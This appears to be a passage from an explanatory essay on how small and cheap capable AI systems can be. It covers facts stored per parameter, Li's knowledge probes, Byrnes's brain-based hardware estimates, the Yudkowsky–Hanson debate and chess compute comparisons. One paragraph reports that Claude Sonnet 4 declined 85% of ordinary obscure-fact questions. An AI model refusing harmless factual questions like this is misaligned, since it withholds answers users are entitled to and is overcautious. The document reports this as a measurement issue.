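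Rounding each parameter to 8 bits loses almost no knowledge, so it doubles the number of facts that fit on the card. Rounding to 4 bits fits twice as many parameters again, but each stores less than half as much, so the total falls. Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one rounding method and used it only after training, so a model trained at 4 bits from the start might store more. No method can store more than the card's 192 billion bits, which is four times what a model stores there at 8 bits.

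Storing facts takes memory but not necessarily much calculation. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time but stored about three-quarters as much knowledge as ordinary models of the same total size. A model that stores many facts can therefore need little computation per token and still be too big for the card's memory.

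### Using the same layers again

Looped models do the reverse, adding calculation without adding parameters. A looped model passes each token through the same stack of layers several times, whereas an ordinary transformer does so once. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) describes two such models, called Ouro, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. With four passes, they matched ordinary models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

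In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary networks both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Looping did make the networks much better at combining facts, including in questions that take several steps. To name the city where somebody's employer is based, for example, a model must first recall the employer and then its location. More loops can help it connect the two facts, but they can't supply a fact the model never stored.

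Repeated passes save memory rather than running compute. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion, which is more than the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model needs. Zhu and colleagues reduce this computation somewhat by training the model to stop early on easy tokens. Search similarly lets a small chess network use more computation in place of more parameters.

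### What models of different sizes know

If parameters limit how many facts a model can hold, newer models should know little more than older ones of the same size, even if they reason much better. Li (2026) tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out. About 40% come from Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia, and many of these ask when an institution or place was founded. Another quarter name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one piece of related evidence, such as a paper or co-author. A language model wrote most of the easier questions.

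Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each, by testing them on six models of increasing ability, from one with 500 million parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest of these six models that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier contains the questions that none of them could answer. A model's score is its average across the tiers.

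Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. It is roughly

score (%) = 24 + 15.9 × log₁₀(billions of parameters).

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. On this line, a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, scores 34%. A model with 24 billion, the most that fits on the gaming card at 8 bits, scores 46%, and one with a trillion scores 72%.

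Li then added release dates to the analysis, using 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the gain wasn't statistically significant. If factual knowledge had followed the Densing Law, a proposed rule that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. Other benchmarks improved much faster at fixed size:

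| Benchmark | What it tests | Models compared | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in many subjects | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 points |
| Li's questions | Facts of varying obscurity | 100 | 0.13 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

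More reasoning didn't help much with facts either. Li compared 30 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Thinking raised scores by 2.3 points on average and didn't help on the most obscure tier.

This is good evidence against rapid compression of facts, but slow compression remains possible. At the top of Li's interval, scores would rise by 4 points a year, about as much as a model gains from having 1.8 times as many parameters. The Densing Law would imply a yearly gain equivalent to having about 11 times as many.

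The scores also give only a rough estimate of how many parameters a model has, with Li's 90% range extending about threefold in either direction. Estimates above a trillion parameters are even less certain because they depend on very few open models that large.

Refusals distort the results too. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, below the 72.6% of the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older model declined only 15%. A refusal scores nothing, so the newer model may store just as much knowledge. If open-weight models have also started refusing more often, the scores could understate their progress in knowledge per parameter.

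The original version, from April 2026, had more serious problems. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the original code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to what the paper said, which made small models look better. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the work in about four days, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

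These figures come from Li's revised version, which no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters. Li also found no clear gain over time among models of the same size, which matters more for whether models can shrink. That finding held in every test that Sturb and LawrenceC ran on the original data.

A flat trend doesn't prove that the models were full, however, because a model may also miss a fact that its training text rarely stated. Across 78 of the Wikidata questions, Li found a correlation of 0.77 between the share of models that knew the answer and the number of views of the subject's English Wikipedia page. Models also knew the founding years of academic journals better than those of equally prominent places, whose founding dates often appear in only one section of one page. Developers could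 teach a small model more obscure facts by repeating them more often in training, until the model was full, so the trend partly reflects what developers chose to teach.

### The brain as an upper limit

People get by on what a brain can store, which may be little enough to fit on a gaming graphics card. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. This assumes that developers have had a few years to make the method efficient. Byrnes gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or faster.

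The argument treats the brain as an upper limit on both calculation and memory. A brain has about 10^14 synapses (connections between nerve cells), each carrying at most about one signal a second. If each signal is equivalent to one arithmetic operation, the brain does up to 10^14 operations a second, compared with 8.3 × 10^13 for the card. Byrnes expects the real requirement to be much lower, because a program can carry out the brain's method directly instead of imitating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

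Byrnes estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores the kind of knowledge that language models have, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. Based on a rough comparison with those models, this knowledge would compress to about 10 billion bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives 100 billion bits, or around 10 gigabytes. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount, and Byrnes thinks that rate is, if anything, too high.

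But a model that stores 10 gigabytes of information can take up much more than 10 gigabytes of memory. At 2 bits per parameter, storing 100 billion bits takes 50 billion parameters, which fill 50 gigabytes at 8 bits each, twice the card's memory. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it takes 28 billion parameters, or 28 gigabytes, which is still slightly too much. So a system that needed the full amount would fit only if it stored facts more efficiently than the networks in these experiments. Byrnes does expect human-level AI to use new algorithms, and the brain figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of what scientific work requires.

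In June 2024 Byrnes raised the ceiling to 100 gigabytes, or about a trillion bits. A reader had pointed to people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Even with perfect compression, the new ceiling is about four times the card's memory. Byrnes kept the 75%, and nobody needs to memorise thousands of books to do science. But the ceiling is no longer low enough to show that a human-level system would fit, so the case depends more on how much of that capacity a scientist uses.

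Jacob Cannell, who has made his own estimates of the hardware that human-level AI needs, objected that compressing information saves memory but makes the information slower to use. In an extreme case, a chess endgame table gives an answer immediately, while the tiny program that generates the table needs a huge amount of calculation. The brain may have so many synapses because they reduce the calculation it has to do.

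Cannell also stresses how slowly graphics cards read their own memory. Each second, an RTX 4090 can do nearly 10^14 operations but read only about 10^12 bytes. If every operation needed a different one-byte parameter, matching the brain would take about 100 cards. Byrnes answers that the card could read a full 10-gigabyte store 100 times a second, and that a person uses only a small part of memory at any moment. A 100-gigabyte store would have to be spread over several cards, but each card could read its share in about a fortieth of a second.

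Byrnes's main reply compares the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. If the brain used extra synapses to save calculation, it should need fewer operations per thought than GPT-3 needs per token. Byrnes estimates that the tenth of the cortex that does similar work to GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^12 operations in 0.3 seconds, about the length of a thought. That is ten times the 3 × 10^11 operations GPT-3 uses to process a token and learn from it.

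This comparison is fragile because it equates a thought with a single token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at two operations per parameter it needs 3.5 × 10^11 operations to read a token, excluding any learning. A thought that takes ten tokens to write out would take more operations than a thought in the brain.

Byrnes had guessed that a language model could hold 100 times as much linguistic information as a person. Cannell also found this implausible, because people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people's advantage comes mainly from figuring out how to do new things, not from stored information. Li's later results fit this reply fairly well, since models of a given size became much better at science questions without clearly knowing more facts. But Byrnes did lower the probabilities slightly after Cannell's criticism.

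The 2024 update's second correction concerns learning. Byrnes now thinks a learner needs much more capacity than it takes to store the useful information it ends up with, because it has to keep track of many possible explanations that will turn out to be false. This would explain why developers often get a better small model by training a large one and then distilling it. It also means a system might fit on a gaming card once trained but not while it is learning.

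### Looking facts up

A small model doesn't have to store every fact if it can search for them. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, which take up 27 gigabytes uncompressed at six characters a word. That is too much for the gaming card's memory, but a phone can keep it in ordinary storage and read a page when necessary. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues, which found that lookup works for less popular facts where a model's own memory fails. Li also notes that a model with a search tool could score well on the 1,400 questions without storing the answers.

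Lookup saves a lot of memory, but it doesn't always save running compute, because the model has to read what it finds. Suppose a question and its answer take 50 tokens and a page takes 1,000. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 4 billion parameters needs 8.4 trillion operations to read one page and answer. An ordinary transformer with a trillion parameters needs 100 trillion to answer from memory, so the small model can read about 12 pages before it loses its advantage. A mixture-of-experts model that used 8.8% of its trillion parameters would need only 8.8 trillion, about the same as the small model reading one page.

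Lookup works better for questions that depend on a few isolated facts than for tasks that depend on hundreds of facts at once, as when a doctor considers everything that could cause a patient's symptoms. For such a task, the model would have to read many pages, keep track of how they fit together, and possibly look up the terms they use. It must already have some of this knowledge in its parameters to interpret the pages.

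A search also needs a query. Somebody who notices that a new painting resembles a friend's old drawing remembers the drawing without searching for it. A model that has never learned about an unusual clause in a type of contract may have no reason to check for it. It can search for problems in general, but it is more likely to miss that clause.

The sources can be wrong as well, especially on obscure subjects. When Li checked little-known Wikidata entries against other websites, about 95% of founding years were correct, but only 25% of headquarters locations were. Many of the locations were out of date. Sturb and LawrenceC also found that 86 of the 345 computer scientists in Li's questions shared a name with another published researcher, so a search could easily return the wrong person. A large model trained on the same sources would have some of the same problems, but stored knowledge of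 a subject makes mistakes easier to detect.

### How much knowledge a capability uses

A model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, according to an estimate Li cites. That is roughly 40 times as many as the gaming card can hold, but no single job uses all of those facts.

A small model that succeeds at a task puts an upper limit on how much stored information the task requires. If it has *P* parameters and each holds about 2 bits, the task needs no more than about 2*P* bits, apart from whatever the program's code and the question itself supply. Applied to several of the systems described so far, this gives:

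| Capability | Parameters | Upper limit on stored information |
|---|---|---|
| Chess well above Kasparov's rating, with search (Braun) | 6.32 million | 13 million bits |
| Beating the best humans at Generals.io | 15.35 million | 31 million bits |
| Grandmaster-level blitz chess without search | 270 million | 540 million bits |
| Matching ordinary 4-billion-parameter models on most benchmarks (Ouro) | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion bits |
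| Solving 81% of the 2025 AIME problems | 4 billion | 8 billion bits |
| Answering 46% of Li's questions | 24 billion | 48 billion bits |
| Answering 72% of Li's questions | 1 trillion | 2 trillion bits |

These limits are loose. The 2-bit figure comes from language models and may not hold for game networks. The model that solved the AIME problems also stores languages and general knowledge that contest mathematics doesn't use. Even so, contest mathematics needs at most a sixth of what the gaming card can store. By contrast, each further improvement in recalling obscure facts takes several times as many parameters.

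Better methods can also ease the limits. If the trend Li measured has continued, a 33-billion-parameter model released today would score about 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond than one released a year earlier. The earlier model had room for just as many facts, so a lack of space doesn't explain its lower score. Many weaknesses of small models may likewise come from how developers train them.

This method gives no limit for the open-ended work on which even the largest models still fall short, because no small system has succeeded at it. Much of the knowledge this work requires is specific to one organisation, such as who its customers are, where it keeps its files and what a manager agreed to last week. Neither large nor small models have stored these facts, so both have to read them.

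## One skill or many

Board-game programs are small partly because each has a single narrow skill, with a small range of inputs and a fixed goal. A chess program takes only chess positions as input, and its goal is always to win. A general model accepts any text, and each user gives it a new goal.

### General methods and general systems

AlphaZero's method is general in one sense, because the same training cycle produced champion-level programs for chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network can't process a Go position, because it takes a 64-square board as input and produces chess moves. So a general learning method can produce narrow systems. A large language model is general in a stronger sense, because one trained network handles many tasks.

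A developer could build a broad system by collecting narrow ones. The AlphaZero network that Ruoss and colleagues tested has 27.6 million parameters. A thousand networks of that size would have 27.6 billion, slightly more than a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold at 8 bits per parameter. Each extra skill would take more memory but almost no more computation, since only one network runs at a time.

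A collection of separate networks, each trained for one skill, couldn't do a task that nobody had trained a network for, or one that mixes several skills. A general model can do both kinds of task to some extent. It can also use the same parameters for arithmetic in a tax return and in a physics problem, so it may need less memory than the separate networks.

### How narrow a Go champion is

Even within one game, a program's skill may not cover every position the rules allow. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attacking program trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

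More search helped KataGo only partly. It still lost 72% of its games when it searched 10 million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program.

KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against three defended programs. The attackers won 91% of games against the updated KataGo, 81% against a version trained in nine rounds against earlier attackers, and 78% against a program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring trick.

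KataGo's self-play games probably contained few such rings, because neither side had a reason to build one. The program learned to play extremely well in the positions that strong play produces, which are a small fraction of those the rules allow. The low computing requirement for superhuman Go therefore applies only to ordinary games. A general model constantly receives unusual inputs, so it may need to be more reliable. But these failures don't show that greater reliability requires a larger network, since neither more search nor a different kind of network removed the weakness.

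### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero revived an older argument about how much complexity a broad AI system needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson doubted it. He thought AI would depend more on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialised components from many companies than on the overall design, or architecture.

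In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky writes that AlphaGo Zero, besides learning without human games, used one network where earlier versions had used two, and had no handcrafted features. He argues that it played better because it did without centuries of human Go knowledge. He adds that DeepMind pulled far ahead without buying components from a wider market, and that within two years Go programs went from never beating a professional to far surpassing any human, without any AI improving its own design.

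Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that humans had needed centuries to learn the game. He also anticipated that Hanson might fall back on arguing that the real world contains many "empirical bits", contingent facts that humans have gathered over centuries. He doubted that these would slow AI down much, because people learn them from one another and an AI with the right architecture could too.

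Hanson replied that the real question was how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple, general tool that outperforms people at particular tasks, like sorting algorithms and linear regression. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot within a simple tool, but argued that programmers solve most problems by combining many tools, and that their main difficulty is managing the resulting complexity. The best evidence about broad systems would therefore be the complexity of actual ones. He thought the human brain was arguably one such system, and that AI would eventually provide others.

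AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists evidence that could change Hanson's view, including sudden innovations that greatly improve a system's performance and important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

Large language models are now the broadest AI systems, so they provide the test that Hanson asked for. Their design is simple enough that a programmer can write a basic transformer in a few hundred lines of code, and most of their early training consists of predicting the next token. The same design handles law, medicine and programming without engineers building a component for each. This supports Yudkowsky and counts against Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

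But a trained language model is complex. It has billions or trillions of parameters, whose values it learned from an enormous record of human knowledge. Language models depend on such knowledge, whereas AlphaGo Zero succeeded by discarding it. Developers also add search tools, sandboxes and thousands of separately built training tasks. So Hanson was largely right that broad systems contain a lot of detail, but wrong to expect that people would have to assemble most of it.

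The two men's argument was about speed and bears only indirectly on size. A device that runs a model needs enough memory to hold its parameters, whether engineers wrote them or training produced them, so a short program that learns a trillion parameters still needs memory for all of them.

### Byrnes's compact core

Byrnes's estimate of the brain's memory was one basis for expecting human-level AI to fit on a gaming card. In 2025 he argued that AI still lacks a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He cites the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm in about 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain also has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans developed farming, science and rockets without needing a new brain design for each task.

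Byrnes thinks language models will never reach human level. He concludes that a different learning algorithm could, and that it could be trained and run on about one gaming graphics card. He thinks training it would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022.

The main objection is that somebody would probably have found such an algorithm already, since it would be worth a fortune and many people are looking for it. At the least, weaker versions would likely appear first and attract attention. Byrnes grants that such sudden breakthroughs are rare but mentions wheels on suitcases, which were possible long before anyone sold them. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, which then carried a $1 million prize and had no proof. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. So a problem can stay unsolved for a long time despite a prize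 and many capable people working on it, although that doesn't show that such an algorithm exists.

The brain shows that a physical system can learn this broadly on about 20 watts, but its method may be too complex for people to discover soon. One of Byrnes's arguments against language models has also weakened. He wrote that models imitating human text would naturally level off at existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to improve them much beyond that. Since then, models trained further on problems with checkable answers have proved theorems that no human had proved.

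The genome argument also doesn't establish how large a finished system would be. The genome limits how complicated the learning method can be at birth, but not what an adult has learned. A compact core would therefore be a general learning method, like AlphaZero's but much broader. Whether the trained system also fits on a small device depends on how much it has to remember, so Byrnes needs the separate memory estimate.

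### A general model at the chessboard

Chess offers a direct way to measure how much more computing power a general model needs than a specialised engine, because both can play under the same rules.

General models were recently very bad at chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models and found that most couldn't consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. The strongest model it rated, OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, reached 758 on Chess.com's rating scale, only slightly above the site's average player. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives models up to a million tokens to find the best move in a position. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles, while the two best of five human players solved 75% of their samples.

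Language models have since improved quickly at chess. ChessBenchLLM, a leaderboard that approximates ratings on the chess website Lichess, puts o3 at 1,334 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, from November 2026, at 2,243. Gemini's rating is based on 13 games, with a 95% interval from 2,038 to 2,449. GPT-6 Astra is rated 1,996 and Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1,867.

The best data for comparing compute come from a Princeton paper, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen played 32 games between each language model and eight chess programs of known strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071, on a scale where the median grandmaster rates 2,730. Stockfish rated 2,085 searching 100 positions per move and 2,597 searching 1,000. By interpolation between those two ratings, Stockfish would need to search about 170 positions per move to match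 Gemini.

Google hasn't published how many operations Gemini uses, so the comparison needs some assumptions. ChessBenchLLM reports an average cost of $3.95 per game for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its high setting. If the price is $12 per million tokens and a game lasts 40 moves, that pays for about 8,000 tokens per move. Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and two operations per parameter. A generous allowance for Stockfish is 100,000 operations per position.

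| Program | Rating | Work per move | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | about 2,200 | 170 positions | 1.7 × 10^7 |
| Stockfish | 2,838 | 3,000 positions | 3 × 10^8 |
| Leela network without search, 240 million parameters | 2,987 | 64 tokens, one for each square | 3 × 10^10 |
| Queen, a 4-billion-parameter chess and language model | 2,697 | 1,000 tokens (assumed) | 8 × 10^12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 8,000 tokens (assumed) | 1.6 × 10^15 |

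On these assumptions, the general model uses roughly 100 million times as many operations as Stockfish at the same strength. If both assumptions about Gemini are ten times too high, the ratio is still about a million. The ratio could also be higher, since Sereda, in *LLMs and path autonomy*, allowed two models up to 128,000 tokens per move, 16 times the figure assumed here.

Errors in the ratings matter less. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rating of only 1,587 on ChessBenchLLM, nearly 500 points below the Princeton figure, although both tests used its high reasoning setting. The prompts, opponents and small samples could all contribute to the gap. But near this level, Stockfish gains about 500 points when it searches ten times as many positions, so even a 500-point error would change the ratio only about tenfold.

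Most of this gap comes from how the programs work and how they were trained, rather than from storing other skills. A language model analyses a chess position in words and runs a huge network for each token, while Stockfish updates a few numbers. ChessBenchLLM rates GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023 that doesn't reason before answering, at 1,643, for less than four cents a game. It rates the ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo at −500. Two related models of the same generation can hardly differ that much in general ability, so the difference probably comes from their training and how they receive the position. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports a rating of about 2,630 for a transformer that has the Llama design of an ordinary language model but was trained specifically on chess.

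Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, which is a compromise between the two. It joins a chess network from Leela to a general language model with 3 billion parameters, and learns to choose a move and explain it. Its rating is almost 500 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and it uses about 200 times fewer operations. Much of its chess knowledge comes from the Leela network. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced that network in an early version with a written list of the pieces, the rating fell from 1,782 to 514, and the system lost every game.

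The combination plays worse than the Leela network alone. The network rates 2,987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), so putting its judgment into words loses 290 points. An AI judge gave Queen's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Bhaskar and colleagues explain that training on its own explanations can't teach Queen to describe ideas it has never encountered.

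A general model could also run Stockfish and report the answer. It would then play chess better than any human, with hardly any extra memory. Hanson had this kind of combination in mind. It lets a model add skills with few extra resources wherever a good specialised program already exists, but no such program exists for most office work.

### Skills as separate units

For skills that a model must learn itself, the question is how many it needs and how much room each one takes. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in separate units, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. A unit might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill. Networks learn the most useful units first, and larger networks learn more of them.

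Suppose that *k* is a unit's rank in order of usefulness. The hypothesis is that the chance of needing that unit on a random piece of text is proportional to

*k*^(−(*α* + 1)),

where *α* is a positive number that depends on the text. A network that has learned the first *n* units still makes errors whenever it needs a later one. Adding up the chances of needing those later units gives

avoidable error ∝ *n*^(−*α*).

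If every unit takes up *C* parameters, a network with *N* parameters has room for about *N*/*C* units. Error then falls in proportion to *N*^(−*α*).

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on six language models of different sizes. With that value, a model with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many skills, but its error is only about 17% lower because most of the added skills are rarely useful.

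If the hypothesis is right, a small general model loses its rarest skills first. It can do well on everyday requests and still fail on unusual ones. A specialist can be much smaller because it can leave out common skills that its task doesn't use. Suppose a job needs 1,000 common skills and 1,000 rare ones, the rarest of which is the millionth most common skill in ordinary text. A general model trained on that text would learn about a million skills before it had all 2,000. A model with only those 2,000 could be 500 times smaller.

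The order in which a network learns skills depends on its training data, so a developer can change it. Putting more chess in the data makes chess skills more useful during training, so the network learns them sooner. In a small network, those skills then take up capacity that other skills could have used.

The hypothesis worked well in an artificial test. Michaud and colleagues gave small networks 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. Each puzzle was to work out whether three particular bits of a longer string added up to an odd number. Larger networks solved more puzzles, roughly starting with the most common. The networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, although average error fell smoothly.

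Evidence from language models is weaker. For some tokens, prediction improves sharply once a language model passes a certain size. More often it improves at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens draw on several units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the unit-based model accurately predicts how error falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast error falls with more training.

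Skills may also depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) mentions later work in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A developer might then have to train a broad model first and remove what the job doesn't need, so creating a small specialist model would take a lot of computing power even if running it were possible.

More room doesn't help if the text contains too few examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same hypothesis to developers who have run short of text, and assumes that training on the same text again doesn't add new rare skills. Some large models may therefore have spare room, so a smaller model could hold everything they have learned.

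### Running only part of the network

If a model needs only a few of its skills at a time, it shouldn't have to run the whole network for every token. Mixture-of-experts models run only part of it. A small component called a router scores the experts in a layer, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

This saves a lot of calculation. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. By the two-operations rule, it needs about 74 billion operations per token, roughly one-eighteenth of the 1.3 trillion that an ordinary transformer of the same size would need. A developer can also add experts to make room for more skills without increasing the calculation per token.

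The saving doesn't apply to memory. The next token may need different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them loaded. At 8 bits per parameter, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, which would fill 28 gaming cards.

A computer could keep the experts in slower storage and fetch them when needed, but this would slow its answers. If it had to fetch all 37 billion parameters for each token, a drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would take about five seconds per token, or nearly two hours for a 1,000-word answer. Main memory that reads 80 gigabytes a second would take about ten minutes for the same answer, but few home computers have enough of it. Keeping the most frequently used parameters on the graphics card would reduce both times.

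If each expert covered one subject, a user who wanted only chess and French could delete the other experts. But when Mistral AI examined its model Mixtral, it found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that the router chose. Developers could train experts to divide by subject, though the model might then do worse on tasks that mix subjects.

Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit data centres better than homes. In a data centre, thousands of users share one copy of the parameters, and together they keep most of the experts in use. A person running the same model at home needs just as much memory, but most of it is idle at any moment.

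## Human level, perfect play and a moving frontier

How small a machine can be also depends on how well it has to perform. Playing chess as well as the best human once required a supercomputer and later required only a phone, but that level turned out to be a low standard for a chess computer.

### How far behind the champions are

ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) ranks Magnus Carlsen first among humans in December 2026 at 2,804, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. Kasparov had passed 2,800 by 1997, so the top human standard has hardly changed in three decades. CCRL (2026), which rates chess programs by playing them against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in May. Taken at face value, the 988-point gap means Carlsen could expect about one draw in 150 games and no wins.

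The true gap is uncertain because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. Even among programs, a rating depends on the pool. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in one variant of chess and 3,829 in another.

Thinking time gives a more direct comparison. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, on a modern four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds against two hours. So a program that needed a thousand times as much computation to play equally well could still have matched the champion on the same processor, given the same time as the champion.

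### Moravec's landscape

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. The height of the land represents how much computing power a machine needs to match people at each ability. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks.

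Moravec explains the landscape by evolution. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but people have done written calculation for only a few thousand. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he calls people "spectacular underachievers" at longhand calculation, which uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. His essay *Ripples and Puddles* adds that a clerk has to suppress most of what the brain does, because alertness to noises and smells interferes with the work. *The Universal Robot* gives the example of William Shanks, who spent several years calculating 707 digits of π by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits while being tested.

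To put numbers on the peaks, Moravec started from the retina, whose function is unusually well understood:

1. The retina reports on about a million points of an image, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections of edges or motion.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

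Moravec then used chess to check his figure for the brain's computing power. He estimated Deep Blue's power at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency.

Later software undermines this check but strengthens the argument about chess. Hippke found that Stockfish 8 needs only 68 MIPS to play at Kasparov's level. If Moravec's figure for the brain is right, Kasparov's brain was less than a millionth as efficient at chess as Stockfish 8.

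Vision probably has less room for savings of this kind. Even if a program needed only one instruction per detection, the retina's 10 million detections a second would still take 10 MIPS, a saving of 100 times. In chess, the computing power needed fell from Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS to 68, a saving of about 44,000 times. A robot might not need every detection the retina makes, and Moravec himself called the step from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation". Still, the comparison is a reason to expect that the savings found in chess won't fully carry over to seeing and moving.

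Moravec's hardware forecast was good. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate already does 83 trillion operations a second, or roughly 83 million MIPS. His software forecast was less accurate. He thought machines would acquire common sense mainly through perception and robots, but language models picked up much of it from text. They could hold a fluent conversation before robots could reliably fetch a bowl.

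### When chess stood for intelligence

Early AI researchers considered chess a major milestone. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Chessprogramming Wiki, *Herbert Simon*), but it took forty. Boaz Barak (2022) writes in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* that researchers also wrongly assumed a program able to win the championship would have to be generally intelligent. He cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's explanation that researchers identified intelligence with the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging. Championship chess was hard for them, so they couldn't imagine a machine that could play it but couldn't do things they considered trivial.

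The belief made some sense at the time. If the only known way to play well was to reason as a grandmaster does, a program that played well would need much of a grandmaster's mind. Simon and his colleagues tried to imitate human play. Deep Blue won by a different method, and its designers denied that it had any intelligence, though Kasparov said he had sensed an "alien intelligence" in it.

Deep Blue's victory showed that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how much general ability or computing power it requires. This weakens the argument from games, because the programs that shrank to fit on phones play chess without the general intelligence that chess once seemed to need. It also means that other tasks people find very hard may take surprisingly little computing power.

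### Other skills that people acquired recently

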